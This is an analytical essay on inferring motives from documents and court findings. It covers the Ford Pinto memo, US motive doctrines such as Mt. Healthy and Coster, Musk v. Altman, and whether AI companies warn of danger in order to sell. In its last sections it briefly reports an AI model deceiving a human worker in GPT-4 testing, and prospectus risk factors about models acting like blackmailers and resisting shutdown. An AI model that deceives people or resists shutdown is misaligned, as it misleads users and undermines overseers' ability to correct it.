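In her 1998 article, Vaughan showed that the accepted story about the Challenger documents was wrong, but she repeated the accepted story about the Ford Pinto memo. She cited the Pinto as a famous case that supported the amoral calculator model, on the grounds that Ford's executives had compared the cost of a redesign with the value of the lives it would save.

The Pinto was a small, cheap car that Ford began producing in 1970. Its fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could push it against protruding bolts and puncture it. In 1977 Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* accused Ford of knowing this from crash tests before it sold the car. The magazine wrote that Ford had then waited eight years to make cheap improvements because an internal analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner".

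The analysis came from a memo about deaths caused by leaking fuel. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* reproduces its figures, from which the separate totals here follow:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
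| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| Cars to modify | 11 million | $11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks to modify | 1.5 million | $11 | $16.5 million |
| **All costs** | | | **$137 million** |

Costs exceeded benefits by almost three to one. In the popular version of the story, Ford used these figures to decide that paying burn victims would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto.

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz showed that this version was wrong about the memo's subject and audience. The memo was about fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and covered cars and light trucks sold in the United States by every manufacturer. Ford had prepared it for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as part of an argument against a proposed safety standard. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society,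 not an estimate of what Ford would pay in court.

Readers could have noticed some of this in 1977. The heading on Mother Jones' copy of the figures refers to a rollover test. The magazine reported that Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year, so making 12.5 million would have taken 25 years. It also reported that the regulator had published its value for a life in 1972, so a memo that used this value could not have influenced the design of a car already on sale in 1970. The article also described Ford sending the memo to the Department of Transportation, which Ford would have been unlikely to do if the memo were a secret plan to let customers die in fires.

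A company calculating its own profit would have counted only its own vehicles, estimated how many victims would sue and how much they would win, and added the sales it might lose if the public found out. The Pinto memo includes none of these steps, so it is poor evidence that Ford weighed its customers' lives against its profits.

The memo is better evidence of how Ford argued against regulation. Ford stood to save money if the argument succeeded, but that doesn't show the argument was wrong. Its conclusion depends on whether the modification really cost $11, whether it would have prevented 180 deaths, and the value placed on a life. If the memo had valued each death at more than about $690,000 and kept its other figures, the benefits would have exceeded the costs.

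### Was there a decision?

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, went further than Schwartz. They argued from original documents and interviews that nobody at Ford ever decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the Pinto resulted from different departments following their own routines.

Research extracts in the online collection *Ford Pinto* describe how this could happen. The engineers were still learning how to run rear-impact tests, and the stated purpose of a November 1970 report was to develop a test procedure. In the test it described, a Pinto leaked badly at 21.5 miles per hour, but nothing in the report suggests alarm. Some engineers thought the test was harsher than real accidents, and others doubted that the proposed improvements would work on the road. Harold MacDonald, who oversaw the design and whose father had died in a fuel-tank fire, thought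 a tank above the axle would be more dangerous because it would be closer to the passengers.

When reports of fires reached Ford's recall office, the staff voted unanimously against a recall because there were too few cases and no proven defect. They hadn't seen the crash tests or any cost-benefit analysis. The recall coordinator, Dennis Gioia, later learned of the tests and called a second meeting, but his colleagues still saw no defect, since the car met Ford's internal standards and no government standard applied yet. The theory that the recall staff weighed the cost of lawsuits against the cost of repairs therefore fails, because they didn't have the figures.

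The Pinto's accident record may also have made the problem hard to see. Mother Jones put the deaths at 500 or more, while the regulator knew of 27. According to the notes to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), which draw on Schwartz, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire each year per million cars, compared with 7.3 for small cars in general. But its rate for fires after rear-end collisions was 2.74, about 22% higher than the 2.24 for the other small cars. These figures measure how dangerous the car was but don't show why Ford built it that way, since a company can leave out a cheap safety part to save money even if its competitors' cars are no safer.

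### The evidence that remains

Richard Grimshaw was 13 when another car hit the Pinto he was riding in. The Pinto caught fire, and the burns disfigured him. A jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million. The California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), and its account of what Ford's managers knew doesn't rely on the Pinto memo.

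Ford's tests had shown that the tank could rupture at about 21 miles per hour, and staff had sent the results up to the executives who approved the car. The court listed the prices of better parts that were available. A stronger rear structure, a smoother axle, a better bumper and more space to absorb a crash would together have cost $15.30 a car and protected the tank when a large car hit the Pinto at up to 34 to 38 miles per hour. Ford had also been warned earlier. *1978*, a history of the Pinto recall, reports that the company had partly financed a university study that recommended, by 1968, that carmakers put fuel tanks above the rear axle.

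One internal report does show Ford putting off a safety improvement to save money. Engineers prepared it for a product review meeting in April 1971, when the Pinto had been on sale for several months. They estimated that a protective cover or a lining for the fuel tank would cost $4 to $8 a car, and recommended waiting until 1976 to add either one to the affected models, which would save $10.9 million. They also hoped that further work would make the parts cheaper or unnecessary.

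The only advantage of waiting that this passage mentions is lower cost. The engineers would have had little apparent reason to recommend so long a delay if the parts had been free, so money probably passes the but-for test for the recommendation. The report isn't evidence that anyone set a price on the deaths the delay might cause, or even expected any. The engineers may have thought that a stronger rear structure would be enough, which the report says further tests might show. In October 1971 Ford decided not to modify the Pintos it was then making until the regulator had settled its rules. That same month, it built the car in which Grimshaw was later burned.

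Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run crash testing, gave more direct evidence of motive. He testified that senior managers knew the tank was dangerous and went ahead because leaving out or delaying the improvements saved money. He also recalled two engineers complaining that management wouldn't change the design if it cost anything. But he seems to have been overseas when Ford made some of the early decisions, and he had fallen out with the company. This doesn't show that he was wrong, but it is a reason to look for support in documents that others wrote at the time. Such documents exist for what managers knew, but there is less on why they went ahead.

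The court's opinion is also slanted, because Ford was appealing against a jury's verdict and the judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the side that had won. For example, they wrote that the car that hit the Pinto had slowed to between 28 and 37 miles per hour. Ford had presented evidence at the trial that it was going faster than 50, a speed at which even a much better tank might have burst.

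The evidence supports a more modest incentive theory than the popular one. Ford's managers knew from tests that the tank was weak in a moderate collision, and cost was one reason they didn't strengthen it sooner. It is still disputed whether they also believed, as an amoral calculator would have, that they were selling an unusually dangerous car.

### What documents can show

Documents are best at showing what people knew, which options they considered, and when. A distribution list can show that test results reached an executive, though not that he read them. A table of prices shows that a company had considered an alternative and knew roughly what it would cost. A date can rule out an explanation, since a memo can't have influenced a decision made before it was written.

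All of this evidence bears more on the auxiliary assumptions of an incentive theory than on the motive itself. In Van Evera's terms, whether managers knew of a danger is usually a hoop test. Managers who had never heard of a danger can't have accepted it for money, but those who had may have gone ahead because they thought it was small. Even a reason stated in a document may be only the one its author thought would persuade the reader.

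The documents that become famous are also an unusual sample. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, lawyers who were suing Ford supplied material to the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group, which passed it on to Mother Jones. Lawyers are supposed to look for pages that help their clients, whether they are suing a carmaker or choosing exhibits for the OpenAI trial, so a damning page they selected is weaker evidence of a company's motives than one found in a random sample of its documents.

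Suppose one page in 100,000 looks damning at an innocent company, and two in 100,000 at a guilty one. If we picked a page at random and it looked damning, the odds of guilt would double. But lawyers who search a million pages should expect to find about 10 such pages at the innocent company and about 20 at the guilty one. They are almost certain to have at least one to show a jury in either case, so having one is barely evidence of guilt. It would be more useful to know how many they found and how many pages they searched. Defendants choose documents too, so a selection by Ford's lawyers would have needed the same correction in the other direction.

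Internal documents can leave out some of the most important events. The Thiokol managers reversed their engineers' advice while they were off the call, so we know about that conversation only from accounts given after the accident had killed seven people, when each witness had a reputation to protect. An anonymous Ford engineer told Mother Jones that anyone who had warned Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the Pinto, about the fuel tank would have been fired. If so, the lack of a written warning to Iacocca is weak evidence that his staff thought the tank was safe. But the claim comes from one unnamed person, and files can have gaps for reasons other than fear.

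People also write internal documents with later readers in mind. An engineer may record a warning partly to avoid blame if something goes wrong, and a manager may record his concern for safety for the same reason. The warning still proves that its recipients were told, but the manager's statement proves very little, because he would have written it whether or not he meant it. The Pinto memo is an extreme case, since Ford wrote it for a regulator it was trying to persuade. The 1971 report on delaying the tank protection is better evidence about cost, because Ford employees wrote it to advise their own managers and had no obvious reason to make the company look greedy.

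## How courts decide what a decision was for

American courts often have to decide why an employer or a company's directors did something, because an act can be legal for one reason and illegal for another. A public school may drop a teacher for being rude to children, but not for criticising the school in public. Courts can make people hand over private papers and answer questions under oath, which researchers can rarely do. But a judge has to decide the case even when the evidence is unclear, so the law needs rules about who loses.

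In most civil cases, the party with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

### The same-decision test

In 1971 an Ohio teacher named Doyle told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress, and the station reported it as news. About a month later, the school board decided not to renew his contract. The superintendent's letter gave two examples of his lack of tact: the call to the station, which the Constitution protected, and an obscene gesture he had made at students in the cafeteria, which it did not protect.

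In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the trial judge had ordered the board to rehire Doyle because his protected speech played a "substantial part" in its decision not to keep him. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning because it could leave an employee better off for having made a controversial statement, since his employer would inevitably have the statement in mind when deciding whether to keep him. The Court instead required the employee to show first that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If he does, the employer must show that it would have made the same decision without the speech.

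The second step is the but-for test, with the burden of proof on the employer. If the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the board would have dropped Doyle anyway, the board loses because it hasn't proved that it would have. If Doyle had to prove that the board would have kept him without the call, he would lose on the same evidence.

Having another good reason isn't enough for the employer either. Doyle had sworn about students and argued with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they gave him, so the board could easily have justified dropping him. It still had to prove that it would have dropped him even if he hadn't called the radio station. Good evidence would be that it had dropped equally rude teachers who had made no such call. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts, and the board eventually won.

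An argument about profit could follow the same two steps. A critic would first show that money influenced a decision, and the company would then have to show that it would have made the same decision without the gain. This division is fair because the company has the records. But a company may be unable to prove this even if it is true.

### Exposing a pretext

Employers seldom admit to an illegal motive, so courts also need a way to test the reasons employers give. Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1964 when the company cut its workforce. He accused it of racism and joined a protest in which activists stopped their cars on the roads to its plant at rush hour. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, Green applied. The company turned him down, citing his part in the protests.

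The U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973) set out three steps for such cases:

1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate reason for rejecting him.
3. The applicant has a chance to prove that this reason is a pretext.

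The first step rules out two common innocent explanations, that there was no vacancy or that the applicant couldn't do the work. At the second step, the employer only has to explain its reason clearly and doesn't have to prove it, as the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). But giving a reason commits the employer to a rival explanation, which the applicant can then test.

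For the third step, the justices thought it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something as serious as blocking the roads. They also mentioned the company's treatment of Green when he worked there, its reaction to his lawful protests, and its general record on hiring minorities. They warned that hiring statistics might not settle why a company rejected one person. Researchers have the same difficulty when they apply an average to a single decision. The applicant loses if the evidence of pretext is evenly balanced, and Green lost his retrial.

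A plaintiff can prove that an employer's stated reason was false and still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons an employer gave for firing a Black supervisor, but thought the real reason might have been personal dislike rather than race. The U.S. Supreme Court held that disbelieving the employer did not automatically entitle the supervisor to win. Disproving the stated reason eliminates only one rival explanation. Similarly, executives who lie about a decision may be hiding incompetence or a quarrel rather than greed.

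We could test CVS's stated reason for dropping cigarettes in the same way, by checking whether it kept selling other products that were about as harmful but more profitable. If it did, that would count against the claim that health was the deciding reason, but it wouldn't show what the deciding reason was.

### Directors who protect their own positions

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts normally presume that directors acted in good faith and for the company's benefit. A shareholder who challenges an ordinary decision has to overcome this presumption, called the business judgment rule. The courts are more suspicious when directors use the company's money or powers to stay in control.

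In 1957 the businessman Arnold Maremont built up a large stake in Holland Furnace, a maker of heating equipment, and demanded a seat on its board. The chief executive, P. T. Cheff, refused. The board then used company money to buy 155,000 shares from a firm that Maremont chaired, for more than the market price. Other shareholders sued, claiming that the directors had bought the shares to keep control.

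In *Cheff v. Mathes* (1964), the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the purchase would be improper if the directors had acted "solely or primarily" to stay in office. The court put the burden of proof on the directors because they had a conflict of interest. But they could meet it by showing that, after a reasonable investigation, they honestly believed Maremont was a danger to the company, even if they were mistaken.

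Courts can find out what directors had reason to believe more easily than what they most wanted, but the two questions can have different answers. Directors might reasonably fear an investor but have left him alone if their own jobs had been safe. They could then win under *Cheff* even though keeping their jobs was a primary driver in the counterfactual sense.

The trial judge had found that the directors wanted to keep control and that Maremont was no real threat. The minutes of one meeting gave a stock option plan as the reason for buying shares, but the company never carried out the plan, and a director admitted that it was not the real reason. The Supreme Court let the directors explain the real reason, and they won. The court relied partly on evidence that Maremont had misled Cheff about his intentions, and partly on uncontradicted testimony that Maremont was causing unrest among the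 staff. But neither side had taken testimony from Maremont. Judges usually have to work with the evidence the parties bring, so they may accept a claim that someone outside the courtroom could have disputed.

Delaware's courts later became stricter about interference with shareholders' votes. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988), Chancellor William Allen found that Atlas's directors had honestly feared that a large shareholder's plan would harm the company. He still struck down their attempt to stop shareholders from electing a new board majority, because directors can't override a vote just by claiming to know better.

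A more recent case shows how judges try to separate mixed motives. Wout Coster and Steven Schwat each owned half of UIP Companies, a property business in the Washington area. Coster died in 2015, and his widow, Marion Coster, inherited his half. She wanted to sell it but couldn't agree on terms with Schwat. When their votes to elect directors ended in a tie, she asked a court to appoint a custodian with full authority over the company. The directors responded by selling new shares, a third of the company, to Peter Bonnell, an executive and fellow director, for about $41,000. The sale cut her stake from half to a third and ended the tie, which left no grounds for appointing a custodian.

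In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2022), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the directors had several motives for selling shares to Bonnell. They wanted to weaken Coster's bargaining position, which was improper. They also wanted to keep Bonnell, a valuable executive to whom they had long promised shares, and to prevent the appointment of a custodian, which could have let investors cancel contracts that UIP depended on. McCormick noted that issuing a single share would have broken the tie. Instead, the directors had the company valued and sold Bonnell the one-third stake they had promised him.

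One useful test compares what people did with the least that a single motive would have required. Here, however, directors who only wanted to defeat Coster might still have chosen the larger sale, because it looked more respectable than the obvious manoeuvre of selling a single share. The directors had also left their promise to Bonnell unfulfilled for years, until Coster sued. McCormick accepted that the timing suggested the lawsuit had prompted the sale. Both the lawsuit and the promise may have been necessary for the sale.

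In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld her decision and combined the earlier tests into one. Directors who interfere with an election or a contest for control must show that they faced a real threat and that their motives were proper and not selfish. They must also show that their response was reasonable and did not coerce shareholders or deprive them of a vote, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

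### Owners who say they don't want more profit

In 1916 Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends to the shareholders of the Ford Motor Company, although the company was extremely successful. He said he would use the profits to hire more workers and make cars cheaper. Financial History (2022) recounts that brothers John and Horace Dodge, who had each received a 5% stake, sued him for running the company partly as a charity. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for the profit of its shareholders and ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But it let him keep expanding his factories, because it did not consider judges business experts.

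Ford testified about spreading the benefits of industry to as many people as possible, although he could have argued that cheaper cars would bring in more profit in the long run. The law professor M. Todd Henderson, whom Kawaguchi quotes, called this "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant". The testimony may seem especially credible because it damaged his case, but Ford also had customers and workers to impress, and a reputation for generosity was valuable to him. He kept cultivating that reputation in his memoir, *My Life and Work*, where he wrote that he was "thinking of service" rather than merely money.

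Other explanations make Ford look less generous. The Dodge brothers began making their own cars in 1914, according to The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford and Ford Motor Company Branch Managers aboard Dodge Brothers' Yacht*, so Ford's dividends may have been funding a competitor. Roe (2021) emphasises that Ford had a highly profitable monopoly and needed a lot of cash to build his River Rouge factory. Roe also argues that Ford could not openly defend the plan as a way to protect monopoly profits without offending his workers and customers.

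All these motives would have led Ford to cut dividends, so the cut isn't evidence for one over another. If he had only wanted to keep money from the Dodges, he could have left it in the bank. Cheaper cars fit a wish to benefit the public, but they would also have taken customers from competitors, including the Dodges. The court didn't have to choose between these explanations, because it found that the company had enough cash for both the expansion and a large dividend.

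Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the classified advertising site Craigslist, made a similar argument in *eBay Domestic Holdings v. Newmark* (2010). They ran the company largely as a community service and charged for only a few kinds of advertisement. The auction company eBay owned 28.4% of the shares. After eBay launched a competing site in the United States in 2007, Newmark and Buckmaster adopted several measures that weakened its position as a shareholder. They said one of these, a plan to deter anyone from buying a larger stake, would protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths.

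Chancellor William Chandler found that they had adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing, and that their public-spirited reason was a pretext. Even a sincere wish to serve the community would not have justified the plan, he held, because directors of a for-profit company may not use such a plan to keep the company from being run for its shareholders' financial benefit. He cancelled the plan and an issue of new shares that had reduced eBay's stake, but allowed a change in board elections that took away eBay's guaranteed seat.

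Chandler's finding was about the measures against eBay, not the owners' earlier decision to leave most of the site free. That earlier decision is fairly strong evidence against the claim that every company maximises profit. Newmark and Buckmaster owned most of the shares, so they were mainly giving up their own money. Free advertisements also attracted users, so someone could still argue that the owners were seeking long-run profit, but they would have to explain why the owners turned down so many chances to make it.

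These cases give directors a reason to describe generosity as good business. Nelson, in *Does Profit-Seeking Rule Out Love?* (2011), argues that American law does not require companies to maximise profit. This is largely true in practice, because judges seldom question directors who say that a gift will pay off eventually. But directors are safer if they make that claim, which is another reason to treat the commercial arguments of executives at Merck and CVS as weak evidence of their motives.

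### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and he gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018, and OpenAI set up a for-profit arm the next year. In 2024 he sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming they had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. Altman and Brockman replied that Musk had wanted to control the company and abandoned it when they refused. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he was suing to hurt a competitor, since he had launched his own for-profit AI company, xAI, in 2023.

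During the three-week trial in Oakland, California, Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). His stake shows that he gained a great deal, but not that he would have acted differently without the gain.

Musk's lawyers also obtained a journal Brockman kept in the company's early days. In one entry, he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Brockman presumably wasn't writing to persuade anyone, and the entry suggests that he saw a moral problem with excluding Musk. But people who want money and people who want to save a struggling project can both have such doubts, so the entry is weak evidence of which motive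 he had.

The evidence about Musk's motive is ambiguous too. He asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which counts against the theory that he was suing for a direct payout. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business, which either a defender of the charity or a competitor might want. The timing fits either motive, because Musk founded xAI in the same year that Microsoft made the $10 billion investment that he said completed the betrayal. His reasons for suing don't affect whether the accusation was true.

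On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, and he said he had not known of a completed breach until the 2023 investment. The jury therefore considered what Musk knew and when. It did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise or why they had acted as they did.

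Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested this would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact and had substantial evidence for its answer. Even if Musk had sued in time, the court would first have had to decide whether his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust. Without a trust, OpenAI could have won that claim even if its leaders had acted entirely for money, and if there was a trust, they could have violated it despite having good intentions.

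### How much a court's finding proves

A court can have much better evidence about one decision than a scientist would. No survey would have produced Brockman's journal, and few executives would let a researcher question them for hours about a decision. Cross-examination can also expose gaps in a witness's story that sounded convincing at first. Each side has a strong reason to find evidence for its own explanation and attack the other's, so the court usually hears a rival explanation.

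The standard of proof in a civil case is low. A judge who is 51% confident that directors acted selfishly can rule against them. Moving from even odds to 51% takes less than 0.2 decibels of evidence, far below the 30 that Fairfield and Charman would call decisive. A court may be far more confident than the law requires, but a reader can't tell that from the verdict alone and has to read its reasoning.

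An appeal is weaker confirmation of a finding than a repeated experiment would be. In *Coster*, the Delaware Supreme Court would overturn McCormick's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong, and if the evidence supported two reasonable views, it had to accept the one she chose. The court agreed that she was entitled to believe the directors, but that adds little to the evidence that they were telling the truth. McCormick herself thought reasonable people could disagree about many of the case's close calls.

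A verdict for directors under the business judgment rule is weaker evidence still. Judges apply the rule partly because they don't want to second-guess commercial decisions, and a shareholder may lose without anyone closely examining the directors' motives. A ruling that lets a company close a factory shows that the closure was lawful, but it may be almost no evidence of whether the directors did it for the money.

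## Whether AI companies warn of danger in order to sell

A popular incentive theory is that AI companies warn people about their products in order to sell them. No court has decided whether this is true. Leaders of several of these companies say that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Carmakers don't usually talk about their products this way, so it is natural to ask what AI companies gain by doing so.

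The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the practice "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks may burst into flames, and adding that Ford can do nothing about it while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop building the technology and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

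A company's leaders could also believe that AI is dangerous, that others will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if a careful company is among those at the front. Newport considers this no excuse, and he may be right. But people can sincerely believe it, so Anthropic's continued building of AI is weak evidence that its leaders don't mean what they say. Even if they were entirely cynical, AI could still be dangerous.

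### How a warning could make money

The simplest version of the theory is that companies warn of danger to make their technology look powerful. According to *The Psychology of AI Doom*, some entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, on the argument that anything that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

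Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) gives an example from the report OpenAI published with GPT-4. OpenAI described the model deceiving a human worker but left out the prompts and help that people had given it. A company that only wanted to inform the public would presumably have mentioned the help, because it affects how worried we should be. One omission could be carelessness, so a series of omissions that all made the models look more capable would be better evidence of a sales motive.

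Others think warnings about the future distract people from harm AI is doing now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points to 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter about the risk of extinction. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the letter's words and praising voluntary rules AI companies had designed.

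The sequence fits, but AI was also improving quickly in those months, which could have alarmed both executives and politicians. The EU's 2024 law gave developers of the most capable models duties that the Commission had not proposed in 2021. If the executives were trying to escape regulation, they partly failed, though that doesn't show they weren't trying.

A third group of critics thinks the companies want regulation because it would hurt their rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yet an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that talk of danger helps companies avoid regulation. Someone who accepts both accounts can attribute any position a company takes on a bill to self-interest.

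Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. The contrast is a good one, but it creates a problem for his side, because if tobacco companies denied danger for profit and AI companies proclaim it for profit, the profit motive by itself predicts neither. A proponent has to say in advance when a warning would be profitable. One plausible answer is that it is profitable when the danger implies skill. A model that can break into computers is probably also good at programming, whereas causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette better. We would then expect AI companies to talk readily about dangers such as hacking, and much less about dangers that imply incompetence, such as invented facts.

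Each version makes predictions that the others don't:

| What the warning is for | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising power | Companies stress dangers that imply skill, especially to investors and customers | They play down the danger when addressing investors |
| Distracting from present harm | Warnings increase when rules on present harm are close, and companies oppose those rules | They support strict rules on present harm too |
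| Hurting rivals | Companies lobby for rules that cost rivals more than themselves | They lobby for rules that fall mainly on themselves |

### The lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026 some customers took a related suspicion to court. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing down for safety, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies six days later. The subscribers argued that the rivals had illegally agreed to compete less, which would leave customers with worse products for their money.

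The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But companies that feared AI and companies that wanted relief from competition would both refuse to slow down alone and agree to slow down together. Suppose slowing down alone would cost a company $10 billion in lost customers, and slowing down with its rivals would cost $1 billion. A company that valued the extra safety at $3 billion would want only the joint slowdown. So would a company that didn't care about safety but would save $4 billion on research.

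How the companies used the savings would help to separate the two explanations. Spending the money on safety research or cutting prices would count against the theory that they wanted to compete less. Asking the government to enforce the slowdown would be weaker evidence, since airlines did well for decades under a regulator that limited competition.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, but Altman thought they could start talking without one. Their critics in Washington disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. Senator Josh Hawley refused to consider an exemption because he thought the companies could collude, while Trump asked why they would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

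The subscribers can win without proving that anyone exaggerated the danger, because companies can break antitrust law even when their intentions are good. The subscribers' own lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

### Objections to the marketing theory

People who take the warnings seriously often reply that the fear is older than the companies. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. DeepMind, the oldest of today's leading AI companies, was founded 45 years later. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), the people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough,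 though some former employees also mentioned personal conflicts.

This rules out the claim that AI companies invented the fear to sell products, but a company can profit from a fear it didn't invent. There could also be selection of the kind Alchian described. If investors and recruits are drawn to founders who talk about the end of the world, those founders will build the largest companies, even if they are all sincere.

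Another objection is that if warnings sold products, every AI company would issue them. Meta has been a prominent exception. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, spent years ridiculing "doomers", and the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek don't publicize warnings of catastrophe either. These exceptions are evidence against the claim that warnings are profitable for every AI company, but only weak evidence against the claim that they are profitable for some, since one carmaker can sell safety while another sells speed. The journalist Brian Merchant makes this kind of argument in On the Media's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou*, where he discusses how Anthropic's image as the ethical AI company seems to be paying off. The contrast between companies has also weakened since Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

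People without a stake in the companies give similar warnings, and some have risked money or given up jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, have both given such warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose OpenAI shares worth millions of dollars to speak freely. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

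These people are good evidence that someone can believe in the danger without having anything to sell. Their reputations and causes, which a proponent of the marketing theory could point to as motives, don't easily explain why somebody would give up most of his savings. A better reply is that their sincerity doesn't explain why Altman or Amodei says the same thing. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic answered Coxon by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company that used fear to sell would want to add that its own product is the safe one, but so would a company that was proud of its safeguards.

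### Warnings and fundraising

If warnings attracted investors, companies should warn most often when they are raising money. Defenders of the companies say the opposite happens, but they base this on a single essay, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic account of what AI could do for the world. He published it in October 2024, when Anthropic was looking for funds. The essay refutes the claim that he always warns of danger when he wants money, but one example can't establish a pattern.

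The timing of more recent warnings seems to support the claim that AI companies warn of danger in order to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $300 billion and had hired lawyers to advise on a share sale, though the company denied having made plans to go public. On 26 January 2026 Amodei published a 20,000-word warning about AI's imminent risks (Kahn, 2026). The company raised money again in February, at a valuation of $380 billion. On 1 June it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share sale (Anthropic, 2026). Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that, days later, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development.

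Together with Amodei's essay in September and the April announcement that Anthropic would withhold a model, that makes four prominent warnings in a year. All four came within ten weeks of a funding round, funding talks, the June filing or the share sale on 19 November. But only about 30 of the 350 days between early December and the share sale were more than ten weeks from one of these events, so a warning on a random date had a 91% chance of falling close to one. Four warnings on independent random dates would all do so about 70% of the time. Even if the timing were certain under the marketing theory, the likelihood ratio in its favor would be only 1.4, or about 1.5 decibels.

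### What Anthropic told its investors

A better test is to compare what a company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. In its share-sale prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and devoted about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks of all kinds. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called these the wildest risk factors in the history of share sales. The risk factors include models that have acted in ways resembling blackmail and resisted being shut down.

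Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, had the opposite impression. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering, and played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

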